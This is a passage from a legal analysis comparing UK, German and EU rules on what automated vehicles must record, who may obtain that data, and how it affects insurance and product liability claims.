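The review also recommended that whoever controls the data should have a duty to give insurers any data "necessary to decide claims fairly and accurately". According to the Scottish Law Commission's summary, this duty would give companies a clear legal basis for sharing personal data. It would also ease fears that authorised self-driving entities might refuse to release data to rival insurers, and so force customers to buy insurance from a nominated firm.

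Insurers and manufacturers had not agreed on how this should work, and the joint review acknowledged "some underlying tensions" between them, according to Mondaq. The review proposed that the two industries negotiate a protocol and that the regulator be able to issue a code of practice if they failed. The Department for Transport returned to insurance and data in its call for evidence, which closed on 5 March 2026. The government had not published its response by 28 July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The earlier review shows what is at stake on three issues.

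Location data can disprove a false claim by showing that the vehicle was elsewhere. They also reveal where a person has been, and the review would make the company responsible for complying with data protection law. Storing a position only when a listed event occurs, as German law requires, would give an insurer most of what it needs without a continuous record of the journey.

Scope is harder to settle, because "necessary to decide claims" could be read narrowly or broadly. An insurer paying the van driver may need only the five basic items. To recover its payout from the manufacturer, it may also need to know what the car detected and commanded, including the images that the new UN recorder stores. Insurers therefore have reason to prefer the broad reading, and manufacturers the narrow one.

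Confidentiality is a problem partly because the data a company releases may later be used against it. The New Law Journal article reports concern that companies would hesitate to release data if they expected the insurer to sue. Companies may also need to protect trade secrets, but that is a much weaker reason for withholding a time stamp than for withholding raw sensor data.

Under section 14 of the 2024 Act, authorisation requirements "may include" duties to collect and share information, and so may operator licensing rules, but the Act's main provisions do not contain the proposed duty. The recipients can include public authorities and private businesses such as insurers. The section's list of recipients does not mention injured people or accused users, but it is not exhaustive.

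Regulations that require information sharing must specify its purpose. Under section 42, a recipient who uses the information for another purpose or passes it on commits an offence, unless legislation authorises this. Consent is a defence. If ministers specify "deciding claims by injured persons", an insurer might be unable to use the same data to sue the manufacturer. Naming such recovery claims as a purpose would avoid the problem.

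### What the company owes the regulator

The Act gives the regulator much firmer rights to information than it gives anyone with a claim. The table separates what Parliament decided from what it left for ministers to decide.

| Subject | Position under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| User's immunity and its exceptions | Parliament set the rules (sections 47 and 48) |
| False or withheld safety information | Parliament created the offences (sections 24 and 25) |
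| A responsible company for each vehicle; safe takeover requests | Ministers must make requirements (sections 6 and 7) |
| Fleet monitoring and incident enquiries | Ministers must make arrangements (sections 38 and 39) |
| Collecting and sharing data | Ministers may make requirements (section 14) |
| Operator licensing | Ministers may create a scheme (section 12) |
| Incident reports from police and local authorities | Ministers may require them (section 40) |
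| List of data to record, and retention period | The Act sets neither |

The Secretary of State can order an authorised self-driving entity or an operator to provide information, or to make someone who works for it available to answer questions. Failing to comply is an offence, as is destroying information to frustrate such an order. With a warrant, officials can also search the company's premises and examine its computers. One permitted purpose is to find out "whether, how or why" a vehicle committed a traffic infraction. This comes close to a duty to explain, because the regulator can question an engineer when the log does not show the reason. The duty falls on the company and its staff, so the machine does not need to generate an explanation.

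Section 24 makes it an offence to give the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety information that a regulation or notice requires. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Suppressing, altering or destroying the information on purpose is a separate offence, and that defence does not apply. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

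The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The Scottish Law Commission's summary gives the example of a company that hides two tests in which its sensors performed badly at night, one involving a cyclist and the other a pedestrian. If the same sensor problem later causes a car to hit a tree at night and kill its occupants, the aggravated offence should apply. Poor night-time results would not make the company responsible for a death in daylight.

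The review chose to punish dishonesty because it did not think a company should be prosecuted simply for driving that would lead to charges against a human. Under the Act, a senior manager who consents to or connives in the offence is also guilty. Ministers may also require a company to nominate a person responsible for its information, who must then prove due diligence to escape conviction. Several developers had warned that the original proposal could punish directors who had little involvement in the safety case and miss the engineers who knew most about it. The nominated-person rule partly meets that objection, provided companies nominate people with real authority.

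Sections 38 to 40 place duties on the state. The Secretary of State must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish conclusions each year, starting from the first authorisation. The Secretary of State must also have arrangements to identify incidents that might justify enforcement and to enquire into their causes. If ministers choose to require reports from police and councils, those reports would provide a check on what companies disclose.

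An injured person has no right to see what these enquiries collect. However, a redress notice can order a company to compensate road users for loss caused by a regulatory breach or traffic infraction. If the notice requires payment to a particular person, that person can recover the sum as a debt.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

The 2024 Act also creates inspectors modelled on Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators. Their purpose under the Act is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can demand information from anyone, order people not to disturb evidence and interview a witness before the police do. They normally need a warrant to enter premises without consent, except in urgent cases.

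Their remit is wider than a collision trigger because it includes any road incident that arises from an authorised vehicle's presence and causes, or could have caused, damage. It would cover the driver in the earlier example who swerved into a barrier behind a braking automated car, even though the car may have recorded nothing.

The law separates investigation from blame because people may speak more openly if their answers are less likely to be used against them. As a result, claimants may be unable to obtain the best evidence. An inspector's report may contain findings from which a reader could infer liability, but it may not give an opinion on who is liable. An inspector who passes on information without authority commits an offence, and ministers can make rules on whether courts may admit the reports or the underlying material. If those rules are strict, a victim will need the vehicle's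 own record even after an inspector has worked out what happened.

### What is in force

No vehicle can be authorised until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. Without authorised vehicles there can be no users-in-charge, so nobody yet has the immunity described above.

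The draft principles leave two important recording questions open. The government's consultation, *Automated Vehicles*, excludes the safety of handing control back to a user, which other rules will cover. The government has also promised to consult later on the authorisation process. It decided that explainability did not need its own principle, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

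Some parts of the 2024 Act are in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software. Most of the permit scheme for automated taxis and buses took effect on 15 May, according to *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A ban on marketing driver assistance as "self-driving" takes effect on 7 January 2027.

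The permit scheme also covers trial vehicles, and permit conditions can require an operator to collect information and share it with authorities or insurers. Applications for a pilot of passenger services opened on 22 May 2026, so officials could impose recording duties on these services before the main scheme begins. The Act does not require them to, and the 39-month period is still a proposal.

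## Germany: the keeper pays and the keeper stores the data

German law also compensates the injured person before anyone establishes what went wrong in the machine, but it has no equivalent of the British authorised self-driving entity. Most of the burden falls on the keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle on their own account. Under the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*; Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1909), the keeper is liable without fault for harm the vehicle causes and, at Level 4, must also store the vehicle's data. The manufacturer, which knows most about the software, must make that storage possible but does not have to keep the data.

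Parliament added the Level 3 rules in 2017 and the Level 4 rules in 2021. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, no EU or UN rules on the use of autonomous vehicles existed in either year. The two German recording rules therefore show what a legislature chose to have recorded when it started from its own liability law.

### Keeper, driver and insurer

Section 7 requires the keeper to compensate anyone injured by the vehicle's operation and to pay for damaged property. The keeper isn't liable if force majeure caused the accident, but a technical defect or software error normally doesn't count as force majeure, because it is part of the vehicle's own operating risk. The injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so compensation is usually quick.

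Section 18 makes the driver liable as well, unless she proves she was not at fault. Anyone who activates a Level 3 system is still legally the driver, even while the system steers. She may turn away from the traffic, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system issues a takeover request, or if she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

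An injured driver is in a weaker position than her British counterpart. Under Section 8, the keeper is not strictly liable to people who were active in operating the vehicle, and this probably includes her because she is still legally the driver. She would need another claim, for instance against the manufacturer, and would then have to address from the start whether there was a defect.

### Where strict liability still depends on the record

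Under strict liability, most victims do not have to establish whether a human or a machine was driving. The answer, or the data behind it, still affects the claim in three situations.

The first involves very large losses. Section 12 normally limits the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries in one event to €5 million, and for property damage to €1 million. The limits double to €10 million and €2 million if the use of a Level 3 system caused the damage or it occurred while a Level 4 system was operating. If the claims exceed the limit, everyone's payment shrinks in proportion. Suppose three people have injury claims of €6 million, €4 million and €2 million:

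| Claim | Payment under the €5 million limit | Payment under the €10 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| €6 million | €2.5 million | €5 million |
| €4 million | €1.67 million | €3.33 million |
| €2 million | €0.83 million | €1.67 million |

Proof that the system was driving could be worth €5 million to these victims. They could still sue a careless person under general tort law for losses above these limits, but they would have to prove fault.

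The Act exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground from the keeper's strict liability, unless they are Level 4 vehicles in autonomous operation. If a shuttle bus this slow hits a cyclist, the keeper is strictly liable while the system is driving, but may not be while an employee is steering by hand. So whether the cyclist has a strict liability claim at all can depend on the activation record.

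The record also matters when two vehicles collide. Under section 17, the keepers share the loss mainly according to how far each vehicle caused it. A keeper can avoid sharing the loss by showing that the accident was unavoidable, but not if it resulted from a fault in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. Data on braking and system faults can therefore affect the claim between the keepers, before any insurer makes a claim against a manufacturer.

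### Level 3: a record of the handover

Section 63a covers Level 3 vehicles. The version Parliament enacted in 2017 requires the vehicle to store its position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault.

For the woman on the motorway, the entries would show a request at 08:14:02 and a change of control at 08:14:09. The Act requires her to take over "without delay" but does not specify a number of seconds, so the court would still have to decide whether seven seconds was prompt enough. The Act also requires the system to leave the driver sufficient time, so the court would have to decide whether the request came early enough.

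The car's recorded position helps establish whether the driver was using the system as intended. For example, it can show whether the driver used a motorway system on a country road.

The record is much less useful when the driver must take over without a request from the system. A claimant may argue that she should have taken over earlier because of thick fog, but the log contains nothing about the fog. Because the law presumes her at fault, this missing evidence hurts her more than it hurts the claimant.

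The 2017 text requires deletion of the entries after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. The standard limitation period for accident claims is also three years, but it can end later. Under the Civil Code rules that the Act adopts, it starts at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the injured person learned of it. After a crash on 10 February 2027, that person could normally sue until the end of 2030, but the vehicle's entries would be deleted in February 2030 if their three years run from the crash. The injured person can avoid losing this evidence by requesting the data early.

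Section 15 also helps to protect the data kept for only six months. An injured person can lose their rights under the Act if they don't report the accident to the liable person within two months of learning of the damage and who is liable. The keeper therefore usually hears of a claim while those data still exist, even if the vehicle detected no collision.

### Level 4: a supervisor in place of the driver

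A Level 4 vehicle may run without a driver only in an operating area that the keeper defines and an authority approves. The law replaces the driver with Technical Supervision, a natural person who can deactivate the system from outside and approve manoeuvres. This person doesn't have to watch every journey continuously.

If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a safe place, switch on its hazard lights and propose a way forward. It also sends the technical supervisor data to judge the situation. She may approve the manoeuvre if the data allow her to assess it and it does not endanger traffic. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre she specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people.

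The presumption of fault in section 18 does not apply to the supervisor. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, she is liable under general tort law if she intentionally or carelessly breaches her duties, and the claimant has to prove that. This rarely matters to accident victims, who can recover from the keeper's insurer, but it matters a good deal to the supervisor, who does not have to disprove fault as a Level 3 driver does.

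An ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out the details of her job. She needs a degree or technician's qualification in a relevant engineering field, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. Before she lets a vehicle leave its safe stop, she must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, the keeper's staff must first clear it from the road, and she investigates afterwards from the stored data. This is a duty to explain, but a limited one, because it applies only to safe stops and falls on a human engineer.

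### The thirteen kinds of data

Under Section 1g, the keeper must store thirteen kinds of data. The ordinance specifies their formats and makes the list exhaustive for the recorder it requires.

| Data that section 1g lists | Detail in the ordinance |
|---|---|
| 1. Vehicle identification number | Letters and digits |
| 2. Position | Latitude and longitude to five decimal places, altitude in metres, and a sequence of points where the vehicle changed direction |
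| 3. Number and times of use, activation and deactivation of the autonomous function | Date and time, to the second |
| 4. Number and times of approvals of alternative manoeuvres | Each time, to the second |
| 5. System monitoring data, including software version | Fault codes with an explanation, and when each fault began and ended |
| 6. Environmental and weather conditions | Temperature, brightness, and whether the wipers were on |
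| 7. Network connection | For example, transmission delay and available bandwidth |
| 8. Active and passive safety systems switched on or off, their condition, and what triggered them | Name, condition, and whether the trigger was the system or something external |
| 9. Acceleration, lengthwise and sideways | Metres per second squared |
| 10. Speed | Metres per second |
| 11. Status of the lights | For example, indicators on or off |
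| 12. Power supply | Volts |
| 13. Commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside | Commands as sent; for information, its size, format, source, destination and transmission time |

The keeper must store them on four occasions:

- when Technical Supervision intervenes;
- in conflict scenarios, especially accidents and near-accidents;
- when the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerves to avoid something;
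- when there is a disruption to operation.

The memory must keep its contents without power. Five decimal places of latitude correspond to about 1.1 metres, which is precise enough to tell one side of a street from the other, though the receiver's own error may be larger. The table of formats gives no sampling rate, a serious omission for speed and acceleration because one reading a second could miss most of an emergency stop.

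The German list includes near-accidents and evasive manoeuvres, whereas the UN experts postponed the question of near misses. In Germany, a shuttle that swerves around a child without touching her should therefore leave a record. But section 1g does not define a near-accident, so what gets recorded depends largely on how the manufacturer programs the trigger.

The list doesn't include camera images, the objects that the driving software detected, or the commands it gave to the brakes and steering. The recorder stores little about the surroundings beyond temperature, light and whether the wipers were running. If the shuttle hits a parked lorry, an expert can use these data to find out how fast the shuttle was going and how hard it braked, but not whether the software detected the lorry. The DSSAD under the new UN regulation would supply that information.

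Item 13 on section 1g's list covers what people outside send to the vehicle, but no item covers what the vehicle sends to them. Suppose a shuttle stops behind a delivery van and proposes to cross a solid line. The supervisor approves, and the shuttle hits a cyclist coming the other way. The record contains her approval and the quality of the connection. Whether she was careless depends largely on whether her screen showed the cyclist, and section 1g does not require anyone to store the image.

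### Why the two rules record different things

| | Level 3, section 63a | Level 4, section 1g |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores | The vehicle | The keeper, with equipment the manufacturer provides |
| Contents | Position and time | Thirteen kinds of data |
| What starts a record | Change of control, takeover request or technical fault | Intervention, conflict, unplanned manoeuvre or disruption |
| How long | Six months, or three years after an accident | No period for the keeper |

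Liability law explains the Level 3 rule very well. A few entries can do much to settle whether the driver took over too late or the system failed, and section 63a requires little else.

A Level 4 vehicle in autonomous operation has no driver who can take over too late, so legal responsibility depends on whether the supervisor approved a dangerous manoeuvre, the keeper neglected maintenance, or the technology failed. Approval times and external commands are evidence of the supervisor's conduct. Fault codes, software versions and voltage are evidence of the vehicle's condition, which concerns both the keeper and the manufacturer. The network data may help to show whether a command arrived too late for reasons nobody in the control room could influence.

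But safety oversight explains the Level 4 list at least as well. The authorities need to judge whether a vehicle copes with its approved area, and data on its position, the weather and disruptions help them do that. The ordinance states that the recorder collects data "exclusively" to improve road safety, although Section 1g also gives people with accident claims a right to information. It is hard to explain why Parliament left out what the software perceived if liability was its main concern, because a claimant alleging a defect would want that first. The German evidence therefore strongly supports the view that liability shaped the recording duties at Level 3, but only partly supports it at Level 4.

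### Who may obtain the data

The Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt) can collect Level 4 data from the keeper to monitor safe operation. The authorities that approve operating areas can collect it to check that an area is suitable. Both can also obtain the supervisor's name and qualifications. They must delete the data once they no longer need it, and no later than three years after the vehicle stops operating. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may pass non-personal data to universities, research institutes and public planning bodies.

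Under section 1g(7), third parties can demand information from the keeper about the stored data if they need it to bring, settle or defend a legal claim connected with an accident involving the vehicle. This is clearer than anything in the British Act, whose main provisions give injured people no such right. On a natural reading, the wording also covers an insurer trying to recover its payout from the manufacturer. Recipients may use the data only for such claims and must delete them by the time the claims expire.

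Claimants can get data in a similar way under Level 3 law. Under the 2017 text of section 63a, the keeper must arrange for third parties to receive the entries they need for an accident claim, and authorities that punish traffic offences may obtain them on request. A driver who borrowed the car can therefore ask its keeper for the entries that would clear her.

The ordinance makes the claimant's Level 4 right under section 1g(7) harder to use. Its section 15 allows only the authorities to collect and use the stored data, and only to check compliance with the permit. It also reserves downloads through the vehicle's diagnostic port for the authorities, with a separate rule for repairs. An ordinance cannot override an Act of Parliament, so a court should uphold the claimant's right. But the keeper still needs a lawful way to read the data before passing on any information, and the ordinance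 does not provide one.

Giving the keeper custody of the data makes some sense under strict liability. The keeper will usually have to compensate the victim whatever the data show, and so has less reason to hide them than a company that the data could make liable for the first time. The keeper may still have some reason to hide them, because they could reveal neglected maintenance or raise the limit on damages. Germany's penalties are also weak, whereas in Britain suppressing safety information can lead to prison. Failing to give the authorities required information carries a maximum fine of €2,000, and failing to store the data is not on the ordinance's list of finable offences.

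### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

The main weakness of the German system is that insurers, after paying the victim, often fail to recover the money from manufacturers because they lack proof and access to system data. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste add that such claims often take a long time.

The finding deserves some caution because it rests on a single article, which Wern and Lenzen published in a legal journal in 2025, and there were hardly any relevant vehicles to learn from. On 27 April 2026, the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. It had approved two Level 3 systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but nobody has published how many cars have them. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering the systems because of high costs and weak demand. The word "often" in the finding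 can therefore hardly refer to many lawsuits about automated driving.

The explanation is still convincing, because the statute directs insurers to the wrong source of information. Section 1g(7) entitles the insurer to ask the keeper, its own customer, about thirteen kinds of data. The manufacturer is more likely to hold the detailed evidence of a software defect, such as what the system detected and how the manufacturer tested it, and section 1g gives the insurer no right to that evidence. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, by contrast, can require the manufacturer to give it access to software and algorithms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses this problem through its rules on disclosure and proof.

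The keeper must check the vehicle each day before it sets off and have it fully inspected every 90 days, but must delete the maintenance and inspection reports after six months. A manufacturer may answer an insurer's recovery claim by blaming poor maintenance. If the insurer has not secured the reports before they are deleted, neither side can use them to settle the point.

Researchers cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste expect the cost of accidents to shift from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers as automation spreads. That will happen only if recovery claims against manufacturers succeed. Until then, insurers will have to absorb the cost or pass it on in premiums, even when the software was at fault.

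### Crash records and data protection

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste also find that section 1g is in tension with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and that uncertainty over insurers' access can delay the settlement of claims. This finding comes from the same article by Wern and Lenzen, but the text of the Act supports it. An identification number, a precise position and a time can reveal where a passenger went, especially if a taxi company can match them with its bookings. The records of approvals also document the supervisor's performance at work.

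Parliament limited the risk by requiring storage only on the four listed occasions. The government's 2021 bill, as printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, also assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of Level 4 vehicles for the foreseeable future. On that assumption, the duty falls on bus operators and taxi companies that already employ people to handle data, and does not force families to record their own journeys. The duty would be much harder to justify if private citizens owned these vehicles.

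A later Deutscher Bundestag paper amended the bill to give keepers more say over their data. The vehicle's software must let the keeper choose how it stores and transmits the data, and the manufacturer must explain the privacy settings in plain language. These choices are in tension with the legal duty to store the data. The sensible reading is that the keeper can decide how to store the thirteen kinds of data but cannot switch the storage off. The provision gives passengers no settings of their own, although the data may reveal their movements.

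Kleemann and Arzt (2023) support the demand for data protection through technical design and privacy-friendly default settings, and propose concrete measures for automated and connected vehicles. Such measures could reduce the conflict with data protection without giving up the record. The ordinance already requires access controls and encryption for the recorder, and the manufacturer must assess the recorder's effect on data protection. A vehicle could also store activation times separately from its position, so that an insurer that needs only the times never receives the position.

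Because there is no retention period, a keeper could delete data too early or store a passenger's movements indefinitely. Data protection law generally requires the keeper to delete personal data that are no longer necessary, but an injured person may not ask for them until years later. The Level 3 rule avoids both problems by setting fixed periods, although the longer one can expire a few months too soon.

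### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The government introduced a bill in early 2026 to replace the Act's old term for Level 3, "highly or fully automated driving", with "automated driving". The Wissenschaftliche Dienste still described the bill as pending on 28 May, but the official text of the Act, as amended on 12 May, uses the new term, so Parliament appears to have adopted at least that change. In the amended text, section 1g lists the same thirteen kinds of data as before.

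An ordinance of July 2025 allows remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle drives it. Under Technical Supervision, by contrast, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre that the supervisor approves. The research service's description mentions no additional recording duty, but it is brief and could easily have left one out. After a crash, a court would need different evidence, including what the remote driver saw and how long the pictures and commands took to arrive. Item 13 on the section 1g list covers only the messages going to the vehicle.

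## European Union: withheld evidence can count against the manufacturer

EU rules set the technical standards a vehicle must meet to be approved for sale, including what it must record. After a crash, an EU directive governs the injured person's claim against the manufacturer. National law still governs traffic rules and the liability of drivers and keepers.

Once one national authority approves a vehicle type, the approval holds throughout the Union. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets the main safety requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds the details for fully automated vehicles and leaves member states free to regulate how those vehicles operate in traffic.

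Member states have much less freedom over product liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, generally forbids both stricter and more lenient national rules. Injured people keep any claim they have on other grounds, such as the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper under German law.

### A crash recorder that cannot identify the car

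Since July 2024, new cars and vans in the EU have had to carry an event data recorder (EDR). Regulation 2019/2144 requires its data to be anonymous and bars the recorder from storing the last four digits of the vehicle identification number. As many as 10,000 cars could share the rest of the number.

The regulation allows national authorities to receive the data "only for the purpose of accident research and analysis", which includes work on vehicle approval. This clause could reserve the data for the authorities, or it could restrict only what the authorities may do and leave an owner free to have her own car's data read. The second reading fits better with the technical rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022), which require access through a standard port in the car, or directly from the recorder if a crash has disabled the port. The rules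 also forbid making the data available together with anything that links them to a person.

Because the data identify neither the car nor the date, the expert who reads the recorder should document which wreck it came from and who has handled it since. EUDARTS reports that the restriction on the identification number significantly concerned accident investigators. It says the restriction was in "earlier drafts" of the legislation, but the consolidated text of August 2026 still contains it.

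Safety research and privacy explain the EU's rules on event data recorders (EDRs) much better than liability does. The recorders leave out the date of the crash, which a recorder designed for the courts would include.

### What a fully automated vehicle must log

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that drive without supervision in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. (Automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature, falls under UN Regulation No 157.) While the ADS is active, the vehicle must log 17 kinds of occurrence:

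| Subject | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Control | ADS activated or restarted; ADS deactivated |
| Remote help | Vehicle sends a request to the remote operator; operator sends a request or input |
| Emergencies | Emergency operation starts; it ends; vehicle begins a manoeuvre to reach a safe stop; vehicle reaches it |
| Collisions | Vehicle detects a collision; EDR receives its trigger |
| Failures | ADS fails; another part of the vehicle fails |
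| Lanes | Lane change starts, ends or is abandoned; intentional lane crossing starts or ends |

Each entry includes the date, the time to within one second, the GPS position and, where appropriate, the reason. The software version at that moment must also be identifiable, which could settle a dispute about a missing update. Unlike the German list for Level 4 vehicles, this one covers the vehicle's requests to the remote operator. But it does not include camera images, detected objects, braking commands or what the operator saw.

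The list does not include takeover requests. If one of these vehicles also has a driver's seat, control may pass between human and machine only when the vehicle is stationary, so nobody can be late in taking over while it is moving. Liability would therefore not depend on a takeover request. The omission supports the liability explanation only weakly, because safety engineers would have had no use for the entry either.

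The log can also make the anonymous crash data more useful, because an expert with lawful access to both could match them. Suppose a shuttle activates its ADS at 08:02:00 and logs nothing more before it hits a cyclist at 08:14:11. The extract that accompanies the EDR data would show that activation came 731 seconds before the trigger, without giving a date. The full ADS log would show the same interval with the date and place.

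One weakness is that the log may be overwritten before an injured person sues. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote recommends space for 2,500 time stamps, which it treats as six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. A shuttle that switches its ADS on and off for 20 trips a day makes at least 40 entries and would fill that memory within about 62 days. The binding text sets no minimum retention period and leaves access to the data to other EU or national law. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

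### What changed in 2026

The EU has limited approvals of fully automated vehicles to small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type a year. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Commission justified this partly by pointing out that few such vehicles were available.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting the limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. A related act on EUR-Lex brings cars with this feature into ordinary whole-vehicle approval. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

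The EU does not appear to have adopted UN Regulation No 185, which would require vehicles to record images and detected objects. The Commission can make a UN regulation compulsory by adding it to the annexes of Regulation 2019/2144. The version of Regulation 2019/2144 of 2 August 2026 lists no amendment later than June 2025, a year before the World Forum adopted Regulation 185. Regulation 185 itself is not yet in force.

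### Why the AI Act mostly does not apply to cars

A self-driving car can be a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act without its manufacturer having to follow the Act's logging rules, although some summaries conclude otherwise. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI systems from most of the Act if they are connected with products covered by certain older laws, including the vehicle approval regulations. The provisions that still apply are mainly the classification rule, a review clause and a set of amendments to those older laws.

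One of these amendments added Article 11(3) to Regulation 2019/2144. The article requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles that use AI as a safety component. Those requirements include logging, but they will bind a carmaker only if the Commission puts them into vehicle law. The exclusion does not cover everything in the car, so a dashboard chatbot with no safety function, for instance, could still fall under other parts of the AI Act.

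### From software to defect

The Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirms that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and that their developers count as manufacturers (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, the text that went forward for adoption). Free and open-source software is outside the directive if nobody supplies it commercially.

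After a crash, the injured person can sue the carmaker, the maker of a defective component such as the driving software, or both. An insurer that has paid her and taken over her rights can bring the same claim. This matters to German insurers, which often lose recovery claims.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court also considers whether the product can keep learning after sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. It also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the cause was an update within its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

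The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but Articles 9 and 10 make it lighter.

### Asking for the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant must first start court proceedings and present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. She can then ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate. If the material contains trade secrets, the court can restrict access to it, for example by allowing only redacted documents.

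The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. According to recital 42, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. If the court asked for a timeline, a carmaker could not hand over millions of lines of raw data instead. The company has to organise existing evidence, but this duty does not require it to investigate or explain why the machine acted as it did.

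A manufacturer can also ask for relevant evidence that the claimant holds, for example when an insurer sues it. But Article 9 covers only the parties to the case, who may not include a German keeper who holds the vehicle's data or a remote-operations company. National law determines whether the claimant can get records from non-parties, and whether she can get any evidence before she sues.

### When the court presumes a defect or its effect

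Article 10 contains five presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered | Defect |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect |
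| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last presumption will matter most for complex software. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof would be too difficult. She must still show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

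Under Recital 46, the presumption for breaches of safety rules covers products that lack equipment to log information about their operation when EU or national law requires it. The recital clearly contradicts any objection by a manufacturer that a logger does not protect anyone from a collision, as Article 10 seems to require. But recitals only help to interpret a directive's articles and cannot override them.

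Causation is a harder problem, and courts will have to settle how the presumption affects it. A missing logger doesn't itself cause physical injury, so the injury is not typical of that defect. The presumption will help the claimant only if the court presumes a defect in the driving, or if she also relies on excessive difficulty of proof to establish causation.

### One claim, with a log and without

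Suppose an automated shuttle travelling at 36 km/h hits a cyclist, who claims €80,000 from the manufacturer for her injuries. A witness says the shuttle hardly slowed.

In the first version, the manufacturer has a complete log that includes detected objects, images and commands, which is more than the current EU rules require. It shows that the cyclist swerved into the shuttle's path six metres ahead. At that speed, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 8.3 metres, so even instant braking would not have stopped the shuttle in time. Unless it could have steered around her or should have been going more slowly, the manufacturer probably owes nothing. (She may still have a claim against the keeper under national law.)

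In the second version, the shuttle lacks even the logger that EU law requires. The cyclist proves this, and the court presumes a defect. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption with test results and simulations, but it can't show when she swerved. If the court also accepts that the defect caused the harm, the manufacturer pays €80,000 for an accident that its shuttle could not have avoided.

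The log would not always help the manufacturer. Suppose instead that the cyclist was in plain view for three seconds and the shuttle braked only in the last half second:

| | Complete log | No required logger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist swerves six metres ahead | Probably nothing | Probably €80,000 |
| Shuttle brakes far too late | Probably €80,000 | Probably €80,000 |

If the presumptions work as intended, a missing logger never saves the manufacturer money in this example, and it can cost €80,000. The directive gives manufacturers a financial reason to comply with the laws that require loggers, though it does not require them itself.

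### The case for keeping less

A manufacturer's incentive changes when no law requires it to record the data. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that never recorded what its software detected has no record of it to disclose, and recital 46 doesn't apply. The claimant must then show that a defect was likely, often with little evidence.

Suppose a manufacturer faces 100 claims of €80,000 each. Without detailed logs, claimants win 40 of them, which costs the manufacturer €3.2 million. If logs would prove a defect in 30 cases and clear the product in the rest, keeping them reduces the cost to €2.4 million. If they would prove a defect in 60 cases, keeping them raises the cost to €4.8 million. Liability therefore gives careful manufacturers a reason to record more, and those that suspect their product is defective a reason to record less.

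Other pressures work against this. Engineers need detailed data to find and fix faults, and approval rules require manufacturers to report on safety in service. Courts could also readily accept that a defect was likely, which would make it riskier for a manufacturer to lack data. I expect these pressures to matter more for a large carmaker than for a small software company that no regulator supervises.

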